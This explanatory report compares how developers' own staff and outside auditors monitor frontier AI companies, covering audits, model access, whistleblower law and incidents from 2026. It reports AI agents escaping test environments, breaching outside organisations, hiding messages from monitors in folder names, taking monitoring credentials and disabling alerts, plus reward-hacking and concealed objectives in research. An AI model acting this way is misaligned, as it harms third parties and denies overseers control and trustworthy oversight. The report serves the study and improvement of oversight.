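# Insider and External Monitoring of Frontier AI Developers

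## Who monitors frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the best in existence, and it counts companies that substantially extend an existing model as well as those that train one from scratch. Employees of these companies check the models and the company's own conduct, and so do some outsiders, such as non-profit testing groups, consulting firms, government institutes and academics. Employees usually see far more than outsiders do, but they have more reason to go easy on the company because they work for it.

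The question of whether outsiders can monitor AI developers as effectively as insiders became pressing in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) repeatedly acted in ways their developers had not expected. In one incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and that executives of six firms then signed a White House document pledging to use an independent auditor or evaluator, although no law requires it.

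### From training to release

The developer of a frontier model first trains it on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt steers what it learns. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which staff can test before training ends. The developer then tests the model, fixes problems and tests it again, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR, until it decides whether to release the model. If the model is very good at hacking or biology, the developer may add safeguards that make it refuse some requests from the general public. If the model lies or does things nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the fault or postpone the release.

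Developers usually decide how to release a model as well as whether to release it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several forms of release, including gradual release, access for approved users only, and hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests. Developers often publish a system card with a new model. This report includes test results but may contain little about how the developer got them.

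Developers usually start using a model inside the company before they release it, though. Such use, whether before or after release, is called internal deployment. For example, an engineer might have an unreleased model write code for training its successor. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), developers will use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else gets them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three ways internal deployment can differ from public use: the company may configure the model differently, give it privileged access to company systems, or assign it high-stakes work.

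Outsiders struggle to monitor internal deployment because it produces no public signal. When a released product misbehaves, customers and journalists notice, and the company often responds with improvements, but this doesn't happen when the only users are staff. Drug companies, by contrast, must send trial protocols and results to the American regulator before and during testing, so the regulator learns about a drug while its risks are still poorly understood. An outsider who can only test the released AI product learns about its risks late and can't examine internal use at all.

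### Testing, auditing and continuous monitoring

People who monitor a developer may be doing quite different kinds of work, and it helps to keep the kinds apart.

Testing a model means giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. The result applies to that model under those conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative about behaviour outside the test setting. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen still thinks test results can be meaningful. He cites fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task,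 they are not pursuing a very long-term goal.

An audit examines the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Auditors verify specific statements, such as how much computing power went into a training run, and evaluate the company's systems and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues look beyond the model because harm can come from the way software, hardware and management interact. A model can pass every behavioural test and still be easy to steal. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early statement from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, divides the field into checks on the AI system itself, which are the only model tests in the ordinary sense, and checks on the design of its training, plans for its deployment, security and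 governance.

Continuous monitoring addresses the problem that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because the developer has changed the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose matching the method to the pace of change: periodic deep reviews for slow-changing matters such as safety culture, an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and constant automated checks of things like a live system's configuration. Employees have an initial advantage in the automated checks because they already run the systems being checked. An outsider needs a standing connection to those systems, which is a much bigger request than a week's access to a finished model.

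### Four properties of a monitor

An insider monitor is a person or team the developer employs to check its systems or conduct. An external monitor does the same work without being an employee. These definitions cover only who employs the monitor. What it may see, who pays it and whom it reports to are separate facts, although in ordinary use "insider" also suggests full access, pay from the company and accountability to its managers, while "external" suggests the opposite of each.

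An evaluator can be independent of a frontier developer in some ways but not in others. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than a hundred people, treats several ties to the developer separately. Under its terms, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, and the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, take no payment that depends on its findings, and keep full editorial control over its published report.

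Evaluators can also benefit from AI companies in ways other than payment. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent evaluation non-profit, takes no payment from AI companies, but it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, NPR found.

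The people a monitor reports to include anyone who can question, reward or dismiss it. Here, a monitor is accountable when the people the rules protect have that power. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that monitors in long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems tend to be users of the resource or answerable to the users. This is one reason to record accountability separately from pay.

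The table sets six common kinds of monitor against the four properties. The entries describe typical arrangements, and individual contracts depart from them.

| Monitor | Employer | What it may see | Who pays | To whom it reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher | The developer | Unreleased models, internal tools and colleagues' discussions, mainly on the researcher's own projects | The developer | Managers |
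| Internal auditor | The developer | Records and staff across several teams | The developer | Senior management or the board |
| Embedded assessor | An outside organisation | Unreleased models, internal records and staff, with exceptions that the developer sets | The developer, or the assessor's own funders | The developer and the public, subject to redactions |
| Contracted auditor | An outside organisation | Whatever the agreement lists, such as selected documents and interviews | Usually the developer | The developer, and the public where the agreement allows |
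| Government institute | The state | Some models before release, under voluntary agreements | Taxpayers | The government, with findings shared with the developer |
| Researcher with public access only | A university, a non-profit or nobody | Released products and published documents | The employer or a grant-maker | Anyone who cares to read |

Only the employer column cleanly separates the internal auditor from the embedded assessor. An embedded assessor is an external monitor who works on the developer's premises or systems for a period and sees non-public information, and may see more than many employees do. Six METR staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data,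 legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

Embedding assessors in a company does not guarantee them broad access, however. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in November 2026. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors' scope was narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees.

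An organisation can also move between rows. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk without being embedded in the company. Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR therefore had the access of a contracted auditor, although it took no fee. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, now has a similar role at Anthropic. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August 2026 risk report. Evaluators with its level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

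Staff at government institutes work for the government rather than the developer, but they still need the developer's consent for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

### Two hard cases

In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, to evaluate its models and test their safeguards from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can observe models during training, follow the decisions about them, and talk to staff. Anthropic pays for the work directly, AFP reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, though the company thinks the money should come from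 pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses.

Accenture's evaluators are external because Anthropic does not employ them, but their pay and the access Anthropic described make them look much more like insiders. A month later, Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the open letter on minimum conditions, which came out on the same day as the Accenture announcement. Direct payment would meet the letter's conditions, provided that the fee does not depend on the findings, but the other commercial work would not if it is significant. The label "external" is therefore correct, but the public can learn rather little from it about how frank the reports will be.

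In a hypothetical opposite case, a safety researcher works at a frontier developer, but her managers restrict a sensitive project to a short list of staff that leaves her out. Although she is an insider by employment, pay and reporting line, she sees less of that project than METR's staff would see at Anthropic, and perhaps no more than a well-informed journalist. Unlike the journalist, she may notice that two colleagues have stopped coming to a weekly meeting, and she knows whom to ask. But if she raises a concern, she has no evidence to support it.

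Her case also shows that claims about what "insiders" know can be ambiguous. The staff building a project always know about it, but possibly nobody responsible for checking it does. A fair comparison of monitors states what access each one has, and uses "insider" and "external" only to say whether the developer employs the monitor.

### What matching would mean

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. Matching insiders would also require timely access and the ability to report, because evaluators could understand everything but learn it too late or be unable to report it.

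**Coverage** is the share of relevant models, records, people and decisions that a monitor can examine. None of OpenAI's embedded assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. They would therefore miss an engineer's message there that a safety test kept failing, which a colleague might see.

**Detection** is the chance that a monitor recognises a problem in what it examines. The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, its team combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI. The team needed expertise and persistence to recognise the danger of flaws it had already found, and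 an outsider can have as much of both as an employee.

**Speed** is how soon a monitor notices a problem after it arises. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, although evaluators often need at least 20, according to a voluntary standard among them. If a fault had entered the model in a training run three months earlier, SecureBio could not have found it before those last few days, while an OpenAI researcher reading the results of the run might have caught it the same week.

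**Candour** is the chance that a monitor reports a problem fully to people who can act on it. Apollo Research suggested that internal auditors may be lenient because they do not want their colleagues to see them as slowing work down. Contracts can limit the candour of outsiders. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's assessors at OpenAI may not publish what employees tell them unless they can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

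By a strict standard, external monitoring matches insider monitoring on a given task if it does at least as well on all four measures. A looser standard lets strength on one measure make up for weakness on another. Suppose, for illustration, that an insider can examine 90% of the places where a problem might be, recognises half the problems there, and fully reports 40% of those. The chance that a given problem reaches someone who can act is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. An outsider who can examine only 40% of the places, but recognises the same share of problems there and fully reports 90% of those, gives the same 18% chance. If their failures are independent, using both gives about a 33% chance that at least one report gets through, so there is a case for having both even where neither is better than the other.

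Speed matters because a report must arrive before a release to stop it. The multiplication also assumes that problems are no more common in the closed 60% than in the open 40%. A developer with something to hide could concentrate problems in the closed part, which would make the outsider's candour of very little use.

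## How well developers' own staff monitor them

The insider in that example was hypothetical, but the incidents of 2026 give a rougher picture of what real insiders noticed, how long it took them, and whether the right people heard about it. Outsiders are trying to match this record, which is weaker than insiders' access would suggest.

### Safety teams, automated monitors and ordinary employees

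Safety teams test models, study why they misbehave and advise on whether the safeguards are good enough, but other people often make the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company makes recommendations to the leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

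Staff can't read everything that AI agents do. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over five days when it reconstructed an attack on it by AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Developers therefore also rely on software. Conventional security tools raise an alert when they detect unusual network traffic or logins. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and newer automated systems called chain-of-thought monitors can check that reasoning and the resulting actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around safeguards.

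OpenAI used to focus its chain-of-thought monitoring on employees' use of coding agents. It did less of this monitoring in the training runs and tests where agents misbehaved in 2026. OpenAI now wants to monitor models whenever they are connected to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so the claim is weak evidence about how the system would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

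Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool. In October, according to the California attorney general, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Automated monitors can cover far more activity than people can, provided the agents can't switch them off.

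Ordinary employees can also notice a problem while doing other work and tell someone. Together, they see nearly everything that anyone at the company sees. But checking for problems isn't their job, and they may suffer for raising one.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board, which gives them some protection from the managers whose work they check. Listed companies and financial firms routinely have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain how a frontier developer could set up internal audit. They found little evidence that existing checks on AI developers extend beyond narrow technical questions to how the whole company is run. The paper is a design study, so its claims about AI companies rest mostly on experience in other industries.

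The auditors could work at three levels. At the model level, they would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do, and whether its safeguards hold up against determined users. This is the most direct check on the danger, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. The results also go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards.

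When auditing the company's systems, auditors would check things like access controls, activity logs and incident response. These change more slowly than models do, and ordinary IT auditors already know how to examine them.

Governance audits examine who makes decisions, with what information, and whether anyone can override them. They are cheap and their results last longest, but a company can look well run on paper while its technical controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 when attackers got in through known flaws it hadn't patched.

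A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own auditors get to know the company well and can examine sensitive material without taking it outside, but the public may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, although it may have conflicts of interest if it also sells the company consulting. It also knows less about how the developer works, and the developer may be reluctant to share secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive employed by the developer brings in specialists for particular reviews but can withhold the most sensitive evidence from them. They also propose that staff who move from a safety team into audit wait before auditing controls they helped to design.

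In principle internal auditors have unrestricted access. In practice Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, and a developer might grant some of them more readily than others:

- policies and organisation charts
- internal reports and system documentation
- staff interviews, incident records and internal test results
- model evaluations, logs, code and infrastructure

The technical material allows the most reliable conclusions, and it would also do the most damage if it leaked.

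Audits are slow compared with AI agents. High-risk areas typically get an audit once a year, and even an urgent, limited review takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI's agents first exploited a flaw to reach the internet on May 26. An urgent review that began that day would have finished between July 7 and July 21, and the attack on Hugging Face started around July 10. An audit earlier in the year could have been more useful, because it might have found that research had less chain-of-thought monitoring than coding did, or that staff lacked clear rules on when to stop a suspicious test.

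### From noticing to acting at OpenAI

After an employee notices a problem, someone has to understand what it means and tell a person with the power to act, and that person has to act. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble several times before the Hugging Face attack, but each time one of the later steps failed.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied OpenAI's research computers with software packages. The notes grew into a message board. By May 26, the agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, though many of them were not supposed to have access. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

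On June 27 a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of models' hacking ability, and realised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. By the next day the agents had built another message board, this time by hiding messages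 in folder names.

The agents then broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Hugging Face knew then that an AI agent was responsible but didn't know which model was behind it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a concerned customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials matched ones it had already replaced.

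OpenAI's staff had excellent coverage throughout. By the end of June, they had seen the message board twice and linked it to the right test. A visiting evaluator would probably not have seen it either time. But the people on call underestimated what they had found, and the leaders handling the next incident lacked information that others in the company already had. OpenAI conceded, in a passage Sabin quotes, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

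Staff can therefore fail to report a problem even when they aren't hiding anything, because they may not know who needs to hear about it. Large companies are especially prone to this. OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who may pause the work. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident as outsiders, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, a period that excluded the decision of June 27.

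### How quickly four incidents came to light

The table compares four cases in which developers' models got into other organisations' computer systems. "Unknown" means public accounts do not establish the date or the person.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 10–13 | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May | July 20 | July 16 for the intrusion, July 21 for OpenAI's part in it |
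| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, while reviewing past activity | Mid-August | September 23 |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April; exact days unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but no later than July 30 | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini test | May; exact days unknown | Apparently Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test | Late July | September 18 |

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending found a way past the restrictions on the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance, and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The government's own systems also missed the breach, and a government investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

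OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review earlier activity. It made the discovery in mid-August, according to the company's account as relayed in Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating first, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The agency that received the email did not tell Australia's cyber security centre until September 15, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

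In Google's case, an outside company, Irregular, both caused the problem and reported it. Irregular had accidentally left a hacking test connected to the internet, and the fictional company Gemini was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed a password to get into the real company, and in two other runs it used leaked login details to get into two more. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reported that Irregular told Google in late July. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reported that Google informed the affected businesses and the authorities but saw no need for a public announcement, because Gemini had stopped by itself and done no harm. Google confirmed the breaches on September 18 after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*.

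The date of discovery is least clear in Anthropic's case. Its models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Irregular, which also ran these tests, says it told all the affected AI companies in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic may have found the breaches on its own before then.

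In at least three of the four cases, the developer's staff did not recognise the break-in while it was going on. They took around ten days to recognise the Hugging Face break-in, about two months for Medicare and two months or more for Gemini. These cases probably make insiders look slower than they usually are, because problems that staff fix the same day rarely make the news. But they include serious failures, which are the most important to catch.

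OpenAI may since have become faster at detecting incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16 over its testing practices. He alleges that on September 20 OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot, but that the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, most of the delay at OpenAI now comes after the alert, and in this case it far exceeded the 30 minutes the company allows.

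Delays in informing the public often had little to do with detection. Google knew about the Gemini breaches for more than seven weeks before it confirmed them. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, although it had told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that these were not necessarily all successful attacks. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI company has identified, and that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address that challenge.

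### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang was a programme manager. The three and OpenAI disagree about why it dismissed them.

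Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any and called the dismissals pretextual. Wang's stated offence was accessing an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting work and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

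OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had broken the policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations.

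On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models' behaviour and to keep working with outside researchers. They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, to a news site. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

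The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Companies need to protect secrets, and safety staff can mishandle them like anyone else. But an employer could easily use a confidentiality rule to punish troublesome employees, since safety work with outsiders routinely involves sensitive information.

The dismissals could make other employees less candid, whichever account is true. OpenAI has given little guidance on which disclosures could get a researcher fired, so she has to guess when deciding whether to show an evaluator a worrying result, and she may stay quiet. More than a thousand AI company staff had signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, which suggests that staff are not generally afraid to speak. But signing alongside a thousand others is much safer than raising a specific failure alone.

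The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR was among the four embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected some employees of frontier developers since January 2026. It covers reports by these employees when they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not use contracts or policies to prevent such reports, or retaliate against the employees who make them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about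 what happens next.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof matters in a dispute like the one at OpenAI because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

But SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Outside contractors don't qualify, and an engineer on a product team may not. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The team that saw agents passing notes in May would have had trouble arguing that the notes met this standard. Other California law protects employees more generally when they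 report suspected violations of the law, but many safety problems don't break any law.

SB 53 also protects an employee only if she reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague in a covered role with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR. The act would probably not protect that communication by itself, however serious the concern behind it.

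The European Union's rules are broader in some ways. Its Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Workers can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. They can also go public if earlier reports brought no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

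The EU protection still depends on having a breach of the rules to report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal research model that carried out most of that attack. An employee worried about such a model might therefore struggle to identify a rule her employer had broken. A researcher at an American company in San Francisco may also find it hard to rely on European protection at all.

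### Evidence from corporate fraud

There is far more evidence on who exposes wrongdoing in other industries. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales worked out who first brought to light each of 216 cases of alleged fraud at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The cases dated from 1996 to 2004 and included Enron and WorldCom.

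Of the frauds that company management did not reveal itself, employees exposed about 17%, more than any other group. Regulators of particular industries and the media exposed about 13% each. Auditors, whose job was to check the accounts, exposed about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, exposed about 7%. Outsiders together still exposed most of the frauds.

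These figures don't measure how good each group is at detecting fraud. A large company has thousands of employees but only one audit firm, so any given employee was very unlikely to expose a fraud. The sample also contains only frauds that somebody eventually exposed.

Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names were known, 82% lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with significantly different responsibilities. Dyck, Morse and Zingales therefore examined whether financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it can keep a share of what the government recovers, usually between 15% and 30%. Such rewards are widely available in health care because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in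 industries where the government was not a major customer.

Health care differs from other industries in more than its whistleblower rewards, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Still, the economists found no sign that stronger rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits, the usual objection to paying whistleblowers.

Employees of AI developers have less to gain from speaking up. SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, and an employee worried about an unsafe test may have no fraud to sue over. If she owns shares in her employer, a report that delays a major release could cost her money even if she keeps her job.

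## How much access external auditors need

External auditors usually risk less than employees when they report a problem, but they can report only what they have seen. A company can give them some of the access that insiders have. OpenAI, for example, could quickly share a model or incident reports, but not what its staff know and have never written down. How much access auditors need depends on what they want to check and how much they trust the company providing it.

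### What each level of access adds

With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Members of the public can do this too, but a developer can give auditors better access, for example by showing them the model's reasoning, switching off its safeguards or providing checkpoints from earlier in training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that seeing the reasoning helps an evaluator tell a model that refuses a task from one that can't do it. One success in a black-box test is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because the auditor may have asked in the wrong way.

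Grey-box access covers some of a model's inner workings, such as its output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. An auditor who can see these probabilities can work out how likely a response is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose a model would give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts on average. An auditor who saw only outputs would have about a 37% chance of missing it even after 10,000 attempts. With the probabilities, she could write out the answer herself and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to find how likely the model is to give it.

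White-box access covers all of the model's internals. These include its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, which are the values it computes while processing a particular input. The auditor can then search for failures systematically, by calculating which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful output. She can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new examples, to see whether a dangerous ability that safety training suppressed comes back. (Some developers allow fine-tuning without revealing the weights.)

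A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier couldn't predict from the model's activations whether a user had said she was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than even-handed answers.

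Even an auditor with the weights doesn't know what the developer trained the model on. With the training data, she can trace a fault to its source, look for text that an attacker planted, and check how much dangerous material got past the developer's filters. Casper and colleagues note that researchers who audited widely used public datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

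Company records include internal test results, source code, incident reports and notes of decisions. Auditors need these records, or interviews with staff, to check whether the company ran the tests it claims to have run and followed its own release rules, which they can't learn by examining the model. Records also save time, because auditors can concentrate on what the company's staff didn't test.

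An auditor can have one of these kinds of access without the others. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack worked in OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance.

However much access an auditor has, time limits what they can do with it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, although it treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators given one to three weeks can usually catch only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Charnock and colleagues also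 suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, but that auditors should get access to some of the model's internals after a significant jump in capability and full white-box access after a dramatic one.

### The argument over black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, outside evaluators of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and limited documentation. Some developers thought this was appropriate. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

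Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated and gave several reasons to doubt it. A model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. Auditors can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a safe answer may come from a dangerous model with a good filter. A developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. And the explanations a model gives auditors for its decisions often don't match how it reached them.

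Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur defended black-box access later that year as the minimum for an informative audit, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They pointed out that black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice, and that the method works however the developer built the model. Their position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. The two groups still disagree about when the benefits of deeper access outweigh its drawbacks.

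External auditors can also sometimes benefit from white-box methods without the developer's help. People found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working out an attack using the internals of an openly available model, then trying the same input on the closed one. Casper and colleagues cite these attacks to show how powerful white-box methods are. An auditor can't count on this approach, though, because a flaw specific to the closed model won't show up in the open one.

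### What auditing games have shown

Researchers have since tested some of these claims with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues described an influential game they ran in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a reward-hacking objective, meaning it aimed for high scores from its training process rather than for the behaviour the scores were meant to encourage. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

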